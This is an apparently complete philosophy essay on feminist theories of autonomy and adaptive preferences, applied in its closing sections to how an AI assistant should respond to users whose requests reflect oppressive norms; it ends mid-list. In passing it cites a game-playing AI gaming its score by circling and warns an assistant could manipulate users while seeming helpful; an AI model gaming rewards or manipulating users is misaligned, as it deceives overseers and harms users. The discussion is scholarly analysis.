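4. The women would nevertheless pass the procedural tests. They endorsed their preferences, their desires were coherent, they knew their own minds, nothing inhibited their reflection, and they wouldn't have resisted the way they came to have these preferences.
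5. So passing the procedural tests isn't enough for autonomy.

Stoljar also argues that a woman who thinks motherhood makes her worthier isn't normatively competent, because her belief is false and she has absorbed the norm too thoroughly to see that. Lee describes this competence as requiring true beliefs as well as critical reflection. That makes it more demanding than the competence in Benson's earlier theory, which the Deferential Wife has simply because she knows what people expect of a wife.

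The philosopher Elizabeth Sperry doubts that all of Luker's women had absorbed the norms. In the 1960s women had strong economic and social reasons to marry. A woman might have known that men would consider her a "real woman" only if she proved her fertility, without sharing that view. She would then have been bargaining, like the Pirzadi women. Another woman stopped using contraception because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, and Sperry interprets her decision as a protest. According to Lee, Sperry accepts that a modest number of the women may have lacked autonomy, so her criticism does not refute Stoljar's principle.

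But the principle is hard to defend to someone who doesn't already find it obvious. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, points out that feminists have different intuitions about a woman who endorses wifely submission on reflection. Some think she is autonomous, while others reject any theory that implies she is.

The word "influenced" is also broad. Walsh describes a young woman who decides to study nursing. As a girl she won praise for helping a sick sibling, and her school counsellor steered her towards the profession. She may still choose nursing because she likes hands-on care and spending time with patients. Norms about women's work influenced her, but it would be strange to conclude that her career isn't her own. Stoljar's explanation gives a better result here than her principle does, because the nurse's reasons don't rest on anything false.

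Lee has a different objection, which uses Diana Meyers's example of an "unregenerate macho male" who expects to overpower his wife, sometimes beats her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. Like the women who took risks, he has absorbed false norms that he can't see through, so Stoljar's theory implies that he is no more autonomous than they are. Lee finds this implausible because the man's social position gives him advantages that the women don't have. Stoljar could accept the result, since norms that stop a woman from governing herself might do the same to a man who benefits from them. But then a lack of autonomy wouldn't distinguish the oppressed from their oppressors, whereas Lee distinguishes them by their circumstances.

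Critics often say that strong substantive theorists forbid certain preferences. Charles (2006), in *The Limits of ‘Autonomy’ for Feminist Theory*, replies that this is misleading, at least about Paul Benson's early work, which objects to certain reasons for a preference. In his view, a woman can autonomously shave her legs or wear make-up, but not if she does so because she believes that her worth depends on attracting men. Charles adds that the problem with this belief is both that it is false and that it subordinates women to men. She seems right, since a woman who wears a copper bracelet in the false belief that it cures arthritis doesn't offend feminist intuitions. But a theorist who agrees with Charles has to decide which social relationships are bad before deciding who is autonomous, which procedural theorists want to avoid.

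### Mistakes about one's worth and one's interests

Other strong substantive theorists find fault with the choice to be servile itself. Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes Thomas Hill among them, because he thinks the Deferential Wife fails to treat herself as a moral equal. It attributes a similar view to Anita Superson, that someone who chooses subservience makes a special kind of moral mistake. Superson also suggests that oppressed people come to desire what oppresses them only when their autonomy is already damaged. If so, the desire is a symptom of the damage, and a theorist who could detect the damage another way wouldn't need to judge the desire.

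Susan Babbitt appeals to the wife's objective interests. She thinks that even if the wife reasoned well, had complete information and could vividly imagine the consequences of everything she might do, the wife would still choose deference, because being inferior to men is part of her social and historical identity. To choose what is in her interest, the wife would first need a conversion in her sense of self, so that "habitual servility" no longer defined it. Until then, Babbitt says, the wife doesn't have the kind of self that can be autonomous.

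Babbitt may be right that information wouldn't change the wife's mind, just as it might not have changed Jayamma's. But if nothing the wife could learn or imagine would make her want a different life, Babbitt has to explain why that life would be better for her. The explanation would need a reason independent of the wife's gratitude after her conversion, because people who join a cult are often grateful too.

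Benson objects that strong substantive theorists confuse self-rule with right rule, because they count people as autonomous only if they choose what is moral or what serves their interests. This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that the wife isn't autonomous simply because she undervalues herself. A man who thinks he is better than everyone else is also wrong about his worth, but we don't usually say his vanity prevents him from governing himself.

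Stoljar can answer Benson if she requires only the ability to recognise false norms, since people don't always use their abilities. A woman who followed the norm about motherhood, although she was able to recognise that it was false, would then be autonomous but mistaken. Stoljar can't give this answer if she also requires true beliefs.

### A life under someone else's control

In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) rejects theories that consider only what goes on inside a person's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several cases from her later work in which people may think clearly and approve of their lives but don't control them.

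A feudal serf, for example, lacks autonomy even if he is content, because the lord of the manor controls the routine aspects of his life.

Another is a woman whom Oshana calls "Taliban Woman". She may not earn her own living, and she has no say in her daughters' schooling. Her children's father has custody of them, and it would pass to his male relatives if he died. She must wear a burqa in public, and she can travel only with a male relative and with permission. Any show of independence would bring swift and harsh punishment. Oshana allows that the woman may endorse this life, but thinks it continues only "because of the will of another".

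The last case is a newly freed prisoner who reasons normally and wants to go back to prison. Oshana counts him as autonomous, because his wish doesn't give anyone power over him. If he got himself locked up again, he would lose his autonomy.

These cases explain why Oshana's conditions for autonomy restrict a person's circumstances and not the content of her choices. Oshana says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. Khader describes another of Oshana's examples, in which two women come to endorse life as a submissive housewife through the same psychological process, but only one could leave. On Oshana's view, the one who could leave is more autonomous.

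Oshana's theory is about whole lives, whereas most of the others are about particular desires or choices. A serf's choice of friends may be entirely his own, even though he doesn't control his life as a whole. Philosophers would say he has local but not global autonomy.

This distinction resolves some apparent disagreements. Marilyn Friedman thinks a religious woman can autonomously decide to stay with a violent husband. Oshana could agree about the decision and still say that the woman's life isn't autonomous, because her husband controls her money and her movements. But it is unclear how the two kinds of autonomy relate. If a woman freely decides to give her husband control over everything from then on, her decision could be locally autonomous even though it would end her global autonomy.

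### How many options does a person need?

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a woman on a desert island, where a wild animal hounds her. She may have to make decisions all day, but they are all about staying alive. Raz thinks she isn't capable of autonomy because her options are so limited. Taliban Woman's problem is instead that other people decide what she may do. If her relatives granted all her requests, she would have plenty of options, but they could still change their minds.

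One could reply that the hunted woman is autonomous but not free. She wants to live, approves of wanting to, and does what she can to survive. In that sense she governs herself well in a terrible situation. Raz's verdict is more convincing if autonomy is a feature of a whole life, because the animal leaves her no chance to direct hers.

Theorists who make options part of autonomy must say which options, and how many. Susan Brison requires a "wide enough range" of significant ones. In later work, Stoljar requires "freedom to do otherwise" than follow oppressive norms, which Khader interprets as being able to break them without loss. Khader argues that Stoljar must mean more than being able to act in more than one way, because two options would be enough for that. But hardly anyone can break their community's norms without losing something, so almost nobody will be autonomous on this account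 unless Stoljar says how much loss is too much.

### Equality, defiance and respect

John Christman objects that Oshana's theory depends on an ideal of equality. Her requirements include a wide range of rights and options, and freedom from being forced to care for others. Christman argues that only an egalitarian society could meet them, so that anyone who accepts her theory has already taken a political side.

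Oshana can reply that her theory describes who controls a life and doesn't imply anything about who should. A religious conservative could agree that Taliban Woman has little control over her life, and add that God never meant her to have it. However, most people value autonomy, so they will take Oshana's description as a criticism of Taliban Woman's society. Oshana would presumably welcome that, but it makes her theory less useful to people who want a definition that all sides can accept.

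Diana Meyers objects that some people are "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive on opposing social norms, so autonomy must be possible even under a harsh regime. A woman who runs a secret school for girls, for instance, seems more independent than most people in free countries. Oshana's distinction between choices and lives also applies here. The woman's decision to teach is plainly her own, but she has to teach in secret because other people have power over her, and her courage and enjoyment of the fight don't give her the control she is fighting for.

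Westlund objects that if a fundamentalist woman freely and authentically accepts a subordinate position, we shouldn't assume that the position itself prevents her from governing herself. If we did, we would be contradicting her view of what matters in her life, which may seem disrespectful. Daventry's reply to Friedman also applies here, because someone can have the right to govern herself without being able to exercise it. Oshana also doesn't criticise the woman's reasoning or values. Babbitt is more open to the charge of disrespect, since she says the wife doesn't yet have the right kind of self.

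Outsiders can still be wrong about the facts on which Oshana's verdict depends. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that Oshana and Westlund disagree about Taliban Woman, and argues that people in the West have "wildly exaggerated" the oppression of Islamist women. An observer might see a woman's veil and assume that she has no money and no say in her family. Even if Oshana's theory is correct, the observer could then wrongly conclude that a woman with considerable control over her life lacks autonomy.

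### Does the theory invite control of the oppressed?

Khader, who thinks adaptive preferences can be autonomous, argues that feminists need a concept of autonomy to describe a character that helps people resist oppression and to help limit paternalism, and that theories like Oshana's are bad at both.

To illustrate the first job, Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and asserts herself only indirectly, because her colleagues and clients then see her as competent rather than hostile. Her career would suffer if she stopped, but carrying on may reinforce the expectation that women like her should behave this way. A theorist who thinks autonomous people live as equals seems to advise her to act as if she were already an equal, even if her career suffers. One who thinks autonomous people take the opportunities their society offers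 seems to advise her to keep straightening her hair.

Oshana could reply that she is describing fair conditions, not telling people how to behave in unfair ones. Khader accepts that a theory can avoid implying bad advice this way, but says that it then implies no advice at all. This seems a minor drawback for a theory about circumstances, since we can get our ideals of character elsewhere.

Khader's argument about paternalism is more serious. The usual objection to coercing someone for her own good is that it violates her autonomy. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people have less of it by definition, however well they reason. The objection therefore protects them less than it protects the people who dominate them. Coercion could even count as increasing their autonomy if it gave them new options. For example, Clare Chambers argues for banning breast implants, and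 such a ban might free women from the expectation that they should have large breasts. Suppose a similar ban stopped Lydia from straightening her hair, which she has come to enjoy. Khader worries that a theorist might see her new opportunities and overlook what she had lost.

Oshana accepts part of this. Walsh and Khader both quote her statement that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to protect people's autonomy from their own conduct. But she also replies that social conditions, not concepts, reduce people's autonomy. Khader answers that when several definitions are reasonable, we should consider how people will use them. She quotes a 2018 collection's editors, who report that some people infer from relational theories that they needn't respect women's "bad" choices. This is some evidence of the danger, though it doesn't show how common the inference is.

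Stoljar replies that her theory supports giving women opportunities, not forcing women to use them. Khader thinks Stoljar can't easily explain why force would be wrong, because the usual explanation is that it violates autonomy. Khader also points out that some opportunities are easiest to secure by force. For instance, the opportunity not to catch rubella depends on compulsory vaccination.

Defenders of these theories have suggested other reasons to oppose coercion. Catriona Mackenzie appeals to people's rationality, Stoljar to the harm coercion does, and Oshana at times to freedom from interference. Khader replies that liberals usually value these things because they protect autonomy. But however autonomous Taliban Woman's life is, we can oppose forcing her to remove her burqa because it would frighten and humiliate her, or because officials have no business telling her what to wear.

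Khader also asks what we gain by calling opportunities a part of autonomy. We can say that Taliban Woman lacks opportunities, and that this harms her, without saying that she lacks autonomy. Oshana could answer that a woman with generous relatives may have many opportunities and still need permission for each one. Oshana objects to this dependence, and we don't describe it by talking about opportunities.

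### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie suggests that these theorists are describing different dimensions of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes three:

- Self-determination is having the opportunities one needs to make important decisions and carry them out. Oshana's theory is about this.
- Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to make those decisions and live by them. Friedman's and Meyers's theories are about this.
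- Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's own life. Theories about answering for oneself, such as Westlund's, are about this.

Mackenzie's proposal makes it easier to say what is wrong in each case. Taliban Woman lacks self-determination, even though she may reason well and speak confidently for herself. The physician's wife can still reason, but she lacks self-authorisation. Mackenzie hopes that reformers can use these distinctions to identify what a particular group lacks and change that. Taliban Woman, for example, needs legal rights more than lessons in critical thinking.

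None of the three dimensions directly concerns what a person wants, so strong substantive theorists may think Mackenzie has left something out. A wife could have every opportunity, reflect skilfully and claim full authority over her life, and still choose to serve because she believes women are inferior. Stoljar would presumably deny that she is autonomous.

Mackenzie's proposal also leaves open whether someone needs all three dimensions to be autonomous, and what to do when they conflict. Suppose a new law required Taliban Woman to take a job outside the home, against her wishes. She would have her own income, but would lose the power to decide whether to work. Mackenzie could say that self-governance matters more than new opportunities, so reformers shouldn't impose such opportunities. Khader thinks this ranking is hard to justify without admitting that self-governance is the core of autonomy.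 If Mackenzie refuses to rank the dimensions, she can tell the reformers what the woman would gain and lose, but not whether the law would make her more autonomous.

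## Can adapted preferences be challenged without denying people's autonomy?

Reformers could help someone in Taliban Woman's position without first deciding whether she governs herself. Serene Khader defends this approach in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which is about what public institutions, such as aid agencies, should do when poor or oppressed women seem to want what is bad for them. Khader thinks an institution may challenge such a preference because it harms the woman, while still treating her as someone who makes reasonable choices from the few options she has.

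### When is a preference inappropriately adaptive?

Khader calls the preferences that institutions may challenge "inappropriately adaptive". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her three-part definition: the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that are bad for basic flourishing, and "we believe" she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and had better conditions.

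Suppose a mother in a poor household serves her sons first and eats what they leave. Basic flourishing is the minimum that almost any good life needs, including enough food and reasonable health. Her preference conflicts with it if she eats so little that she falls ill, but not if she only gives her sons the tastier pieces. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to have formed unconsciously.

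The second part of the definition excludes a woman who fasts for her faith and has always had everything she needed. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. But without a causal link, this part excludes too little. A man who grew up poor would satisfy it even if he smokes for the same reasons as his rich neighbour. *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences* (Weimer, 2017) quotes a 2012 version in which Khader does require a causal link. Such a link exists, for example, if the preference would disappear once the person had better conditions or knew the facts.

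The third part is a prediction. If the mother would eat properly once the family had enough food and she had talked the matter over, her preference is inappropriately adaptive. If nothing would change her mind, it isn't, however ill she becomes. The earlier version used "might", which excludes very few preferences because almost anyone might be persuaded of almost anything. The later version's "would" requires much better evidence.

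### Why harm matters more than autonomy

An institution that wants to stay neutral about the good life could try to challenge only preferences that fail a procedural test of autonomy. Khader (2009) argues that this would pick out the wrong preferences and give institutions poor guidance. The mother, for example, may have thought about her meals and decided that a good mother eats last. She would then pass the test, and the institution would have no reason to ask about her health. If she failed, the obvious remedy would be to help her reflect, but the household would still be short of food.

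Strong substantive accounts of autonomy would count the mother's preference as a problem, but Khader thinks they wrongly encourage getting people to abandon their existing values. The reviewer objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how to treat people. It may be wrong to tell the mother to give up her culture, but it doesn't follow that she is autonomous. This is a fair criticism of Khader's argument about autonomy, but it doesn't affect her definition of adaptive preferences, which doesn't mention autonomy and which an institution could use whichever theory of autonomy is true.

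Khader also rejects the view, which she attributes to Sen, Nussbaum and Anita Superson, that people with adapted preferences generally don't want what is good for them. She thinks such people usually fail to want it only in some parts of their lives. The mother may accept less food than her sons but still value her health, hide a little money from her husband, and insist that her daughter see a doctor. An aid worker who notices this can appeal to her existing concern for her health by asking how she expects to stay well on so little food. The reviewer doubts that the other theorists had overlooked this point. Nussbaum's portrait of Vasanti, who hated being abused but thought women had to put up with it, supports the reviewer's doubt.

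### How outsiders misread a choice

Khader describes three mistakes that can make an outsider see an adapted preference where there is none. One is "psychologizing the structural", or treating a choice among bad options as if it showed what the person really wants.

Another mistake is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on her. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and she depends on him for money and safety. She doesn't undervalue her health or lack courage. Khader thinks outsiders misread such women when they treat flourishing as a single quantity, and so don't see that a person may have to give up one part of it to keep another. The reviewer finds the example odd, because the woman could simply be choosing the lesser evil, a later death from HIV over an earlier one from hunger or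 assault. On either reading, telling her to use condoms would do little to help her.

Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation. Someone who has only known small households might think that a woman who lives with her husband's parents has given up her independence, and overlook the company and help with the children that she gets.

### The girl who leaves school to marry

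Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. It allows institutions to act on a judgement about what makes a life good (the perfectionism), but they must work out with the people concerned what that judgement means in practice (the deliberation).

A case from Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, shows how the method would work. A teenage girl accepts the husband her parents have proposed. Where she lives, girls who finish school can't get decent jobs, and marriage offers some security.

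An aid agency would begin with a vague idea of flourishing that people from many cultures could accept. This idea might include education, but not a set number of years that a girl needs. If a girl left school early, the agency would then have a reason to look more closely, but not yet a reason to intervene.

The agency would next ask the girl why she is leaving. Khader mentions violence at school, a lack of opportunities and a wish to escape controlling parents as possible reasons. This girl is leaving because there are no jobs, so she may have no adapted preference. If the agency ran a campaign to raise her aspirations, it would be trying to change her mind when the problem is the local economy. But Khader adds that a girl who is right about the jobs may also believe it is wrong for women to earn money. That belief could keep her at home even after employers started hiring women, so it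 might be inappropriately adaptive.

The agency and the girl would then look for better conditions to try. These might include paid work for girls who finish school and a chance to meet women who earn their own living. Khader warns against taking away the option of marriage before there is a realistic replacement that the girl herself sees as an opportunity. Some programmes have done harm by denying loans to girls who left school.

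The agency can also revise its idea of flourishing based on what it learns. The girls might persuade its staff that two years of trade training would help them more than another two years in a classroom. The agency would then have been wrong about what kind of education they needed, though not about the value of education.

### Terlazzo's objection and her alternative

Rosa Terlazzo admires Khader's account but thinks its perfectionism makes it disrespectful. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), she distinguishes two kinds of respect that we owe people. Primary recognition respect means letting them live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect means not denying the value of their preferences merely because these conflict with an official list of goods. A government that leaves a hermit alone in his cave shows him the first kind of respect, but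 it fails to show him the second if it announces that company is essential to a human life and that he has chosen badly.

In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) therefore defines adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy. She calls her account of autonomy indirectly substantive because it places requirements on the options a person had, but not on the option the person prefers. The hermit's preference is autonomous if he reflected on it while he had other valuable ways to live. Another man with the same preference might lack autonomy because he never had such alternatives. The government can say that the second man had too few options without saying that a hermit's life is bad.

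The two theories disagree about a woman who has never had a valuable alternative but would keep her preference if she got one. Khader wouldn't call the preference adaptive, because better conditions wouldn't change it. Terlazzo would, because, as Weimer points out, she requires that a preference has actually survived the presence of alternatives. Terlazzo's standard involves less guesswork. But it could also classify a healthy woman's love of farming as adaptive because she has never had the chance to do anything else, and a government looking for injustice would have more urgent cases.

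Weimer finds a tension in Khader's theory too. Khader exempts a harmful preference, treating it as really the person's own, if it would survive better conditions. But a mother who would go hungry under any conditions is just as ill as one who would stop if conditions improved, so if harm is the whole problem, it is hard to see why the difference should matter. Weimer thinks Khader can justify the exemption only by appealing to autonomy. He proposes calling a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person had no alternative that she herself thought worth considering. On this view, society should leave a depressed man alone if he seriously considered getting help and decided against it.

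Weimer's objection is convincing. Khader's definition never mentions autonomy, but its third part protects much the same thing by letting a person's settled view of her own life outweigh other people's opinion of what is good for her. But Weimer's own proposal may protect too much, because depression can affect which options a man thinks are worth considering and how seriously he considers them.

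### Is the prediction just hypothetical preference again?

Nussbaum criticised theories that correct people's preferences to match what they would want with better information. Khader's third condition also depends on what someone would want in other circumstances, so it may seem to reintroduce such a theory.

Khader's account shares only some of the problems of theories that say something is good for the mother because she would want it if she knew more. Khader first judges that going hungry is bad for her, then predicts what she would want in order to decide whether institutions should try to change her preference. But that prediction is still difficult to check. If the mother changes her mind after a year in a programme, she may have seen that she was wrong, or she may have picked up the views of the people running it.

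Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. A woman of sixty who has built her life around serving her family might become a different person if she took up a career. That person might pity her former self, but even a lasting change wouldn't prove that the woman of sixty had been mistaken.

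Small loans partly test the prediction, because they improve women's conditions without anyone telling them what to want. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after receiving such loans. According to the essay, neither Nussbaum's view that preferences adapt nor Harriet Baber's view that people choose rationally among bad options explains this well enough. It instead uses recognition theory, which is about people's need for respect from others. If a woman's neighbours respect her for deferring to her husband, a loan won't make her want to stop.

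Khader can say that the loans didn't improve conditions enough. She holds that income empowers a woman only if it helps her flourish, and that it may not help if her husband becomes more violent when she earns more. The reviewer answers that the remedy is to raise her income and reduce the violence. Both points are reasonable, but they show that the prediction is hard to refute, because whenever a woman keeps her preference, someone can name a condition that hasn't improved yet. An institution should therefore say in advance what it will change and how long it will wait before accepting that the preference is hers.

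### Who calls the meeting, and what if she says no?

Khader relies on joint deliberation to keep outsiders from imposing their values. But someone has to organise the meeting, choose the topic and decide whether husbands may attend. If the organiser also gives out loans, women may say whatever they think will get them one. Keeping the shared idea of flourishing vague doesn't remove this problem. Everyone can agree that health matters and still disagree about whether a mother should eat before her sons. The organiser may have the most influence over which answer is recorded.

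The women's refusals are a partial safeguard if the organiser listens to them. Khader argues that people who seem mistaken about their own good are often right about what they would lose from a change. For example, some of the Pirzadi women depend on income from a shrine, which attracts money partly because the women are visibly pure. They could lose their living if reformers ended veiling. A ban on beauty treatments might free some women from an oppressive standard but deprive disabled women of a way to resist the idea that they have no sexuality. A reformer who overrules such objections loses information that would have improved the plan.

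Other refusals are harder to answer. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice (2020)* supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". The mother might believe that women need less food, in which case a nurse could correct her. She might choose to eat less because there isn't enough, in which case the family needs more food. But if eating last is part of what she thinks makes her a good mother, trying to change this could cause her lasting distress and make her less able to act. The article adds that some people hold certain values sacred and think it wrong even to compare them with anything else, so for them taking part in the deliberation would itself violate those values.

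Khader admits that people who truly don't prefer flourishing are difficult cases for her theory. The reviewer suggests pointing out that their preferences help sustain oppression and so harm others. For example, a mother who eats last teaches her daughter to do the same. That is a good reason to raise the matter with the mother, and a better reason to make sure the daughter gets enough to eat. But it would be a poor reason to pressure the mother, because that would place the burden on her for a custom she didn't invent.

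### What an assistant could do of this

Suppose the mother asks an AI assistant for a cheap weekly meal plan in which her sons get the meat and she has whatever is left. The assistant can carry out the early steps of Khader's procedure. When it gives her the plan, it can tell her that her portions come to about 1,100 calories a day and ask whether she meant to leave herself so little.

*Adaptive preferences in medicine* recommends trying to understand how a preference came to make sense to a person in her circumstances, before she met the doctor. An assistant could take the same interest in the mother's answer. If money is short, it can plan meals that feed everyone, using more lentils and eggs, and look for a nearby food bank. If she says that mothers eat last, it can ask how she feels about that. And if she mentioned earlier that she worries about being tired all the time, it can point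 out that her tiredness may be connected to how she eats. That would appeal to her own concern for her health, as Khader recommends.

An assistant can't take most of the later steps. It can't raise the family's income or stop her mother-in-law from complaining when she takes a full plate. It also has only her account, so it may not find out that her husband would gladly eat less. A women's group could visit the house, lend her money, or agree that all its members will start eating with their families, so that none of them has to be the first. The assistant could help her find such a group or write to it.

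She also cannot easily revise the assistant's idea of flourishing. She can correct it about her own life, and it may adjust for the rest of the conversation. But the company that built it decided what would make it raise a concern, and she and other users like her probably had no part in that decision. Khader's procedure would require the company to consult them, and to change the assistant when they showed that it was raising the wrong concerns.

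## Should an AI assistant defer to endorsed preferences formed under oppression?

To decide when its assistant should raise a concern, a company has to decide what the assistant is supposed to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possibilities: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, and values.

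An invented case, similar to the Deferential Wife's, helps show how they differ. Ruth asks an AI assistant to write a polite letter turning down a promotion. She explains that her husband doesn't want her to take the job and that she agrees with him. The assistant knows nothing else about her.

### Gabriel's six targets

An AI system that follows instructions may take them too literally. Gabriel mentions one that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without finishing the race. An assistant that grasps Ruth's intention would avoid that kind of mistake, realising, for instance, that she wants to stay on good terms with her manager. But people's intentions can also be misinformed, irrational or harmful.

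The assistant could instead infer what Ruth wants from how she behaves. Gabriel sees practical advantages in this, since the data are available and the system can act when nobody has time to give it instructions. But he sees three problems with treating such preferences as authoritative. People sometimes prefer what harms them, for example because of addiction. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and acting on these can restrict those people's freedom. And, as Gabriel notes with reference to Sen, preferences adapt to deprivation, so an AI that serves them could perpetuate discrimination.

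Ruth's request may involve the last two problems at once. Her husband has a preference about her career, and she has adopted it. If the couple shared an assistant that added up their preferences, his wish would count twice.

An assistant that served informed preferences would correct some errors. If Ruth wrongly thinks the new job involves moving to another city, the assistant could tell her that it doesn't. But Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that someone can have all the facts, reason well about how to get what she wants, and still want something that harms her. If Ruth thinks a wife shouldn't earn more than her husband, better information about the salary will only confirm her decision. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel replies that these philosophers disagree about which aims reason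 rules out.

Gabriel finds more agreement about people's interests, which include health, security, education, relationships, self-worth and autonomy. An assistant that served Ruth's interests wouldn't help her to harm herself. But Gabriel thinks interests are not enough, because different people's interests conflict and because something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it. For example, a person might benefit from stealing.

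Ruth's case suggests two further reasons. The decision is about her own job, so what she wants should matter even if she would be better off accepting. And if autonomy is one of her interests, the assistant can't work out what is in her interest without considering whether her preference is autonomous, which was the original question.

Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, meaning that it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. Such a system could follow the user's directions within moral limits. For example, if it applied John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm others, it would write the letter. Gabriel also suggests that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs. But if Ruth's community believes that wives should defer, those beliefs may be why she wants the letter. Gabriel recognises that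 it matters who chooses the values, and looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

### What would a good assistant do?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) start from the assistant's job instead of the user's preferences, and argue that an AI system should meet the standards that fit its role. They think developers already do something like this. The people who rate answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

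Adaptation to oppressive conditions is a problem for the usual approach to preferences that change. When someone changes her mind because she has learned something, an assistant can serve her better-informed preference. When she adapts to oppression, her new preference is no more informed or rational than the old one, so the assistant has no such reason to favour it. If the assistant serves whatever she wants now, it also risks manipulating what she wants.

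Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would remain uncertain about a person's preferences and avoid assuming that they carry over from one context to another. If the person faced a hard choice, the assistant would help her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option was best. It would respect her values, which can take priority over a momentary request, and allow them to change. It would also respect other people.

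This suggests that the assistant shouldn't conclude from one letter that Ruth never wants a promotion, and that it could help her compare the options if she were torn. But Ruth says she agrees with her husband. If her agreement expresses her values, respecting those values means writing the letter, however she came to hold them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details to negotiation among everyone with a stake in the assistant's behaviour. That would give a say to women like Ruth, who currently lack one, and also to their husbands.

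### Could a richer record of her values help?

We can't tell Ruth's reasons from her choice alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes the same problem when someone puts her career before her relationships, which she might do out of ambition or because of social pressure. It also criticises developers who write principles such as "be helpful" in ordinary language and leave the AI to interpret them. If a student asks such an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, it could respond in three different ways, depending on what it takes "helpful" to mean.

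One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which record why people care about things and place some limits on what counts as a value. One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. In one study, an AI interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether she could consult mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its results were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

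An assistant could similarly ask Ruth what she considered when she made her decision. If she was thinking about how angry her husband would be, the method wouldn't count avoiding his anger as a value, because it is a means to a quiet life, but the assistant would learn that she was under pressure. If she was thinking about how to be a good wife, and this matters to her for its own sake, the method would count it as one of her values, even though she might hold it only because nobody ever encouraged her to be anything else. So the method can help an assistant distinguish values from pressure, but it can't identify which values are adapted.

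Edelman and colleagues hope that their models will also distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. But Ruth may have grown up with her values and never changed them. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and they don't yet know how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation. An assistant that kept asking Ruth what she really cared about, and stopped only when she no longer mentioned her husband, might look helpful to its designers even if it was manipulating her.

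### Ruth's letter under each theory of autonomy

Theorists of autonomy disagree about Ruth, and most of them would need to know more about her before they could reach a verdict.

| Account | Is the preference her own? | What else matters? | What follows for the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes, if she accepts it as her motive, even wearily | Whether she means it when she says she agrees | Write it |
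| Friedman | Yes, if it reflects what she cares about | Whether her husband threatens or controls her | Write it, but ask if she seems afraid |
| Christman | Yes, unless she would disown it after considering how she came to have it | How she came to agree | Write it, since only she can reflect on her past |
| Colburn | Yes, if she could know the true explanation and still want this | Whether she is deceiving herself about her reasons | Write it, but don't invent reasons for her |
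| Westlund | Yes, if she feels she owes critics an answer | How she responds when someone challenges her | Write it, even if she won't explain herself to a chatbot |
| Benson's later view | Yes, if she thinks she is competent to answer for it | Whether she thinks she is incapable of deciding for herself | Write it, without adding to her self-doubt |
| McLeod | No, if she is endorsing her own subjection | Whether she defers about everything or only about this | Treat her judgement as worth hearing |
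| Stoljar | No, if oppressive norms of femininity influenced it | Her reasons for agreeing | Discuss those reasons if she wants to |
| Oshana | It depends on whether she controls her life | Whether she could take the job against her husband's wishes | Avoid giving him more control |
| Terlazzo | Yes, if she reflected while she had other valuable options | Whether she could really have taken the promotion | Help her find out, if she is unsure |
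| Khader | She can set this question aside | Whether turning the job down threatens her basic flourishing | Write it, unless she needs the job for something basic |

Suppose Ruth explains that the new job would keep her away three nights a week, and that she and her husband want one parent at home while their children are small. Most of these theorists would then be more confident that the preference is her own. Stoljar might still ask why Ruth should be the one to stay at home.

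If Ruth says instead that a wife shouldn't earn more than her husband, the theorists disagree. Frankfurt would accept the preference as hers, and so would Friedman if nobody has coerced her. Stoljar would say it isn't autonomous. Khader would ask whether turning the job down does Ruth serious harm. It may not, since she keeps her current job, so an institution that followed Khader might have no reason to challenge the preference, even though Stoljar would reject it as not autonomous. It would have a reason if Ruth needed the extra money for medical treatment.

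Ruth could also say that her husband will make her life miserable if she accepts. The assistant would then have something more urgent to discuss with her than whether her agreement is authentic.

### Five ways to respond

The assistant has five main options:

1. It can comply by writing the letter.
2. It can comply and add information. For example, it could mention that some employers let people postpone a promotion, and offer a second version of the letter that asks about this.
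3. It can ask Ruth a question.
4. It can decline to write the letter.
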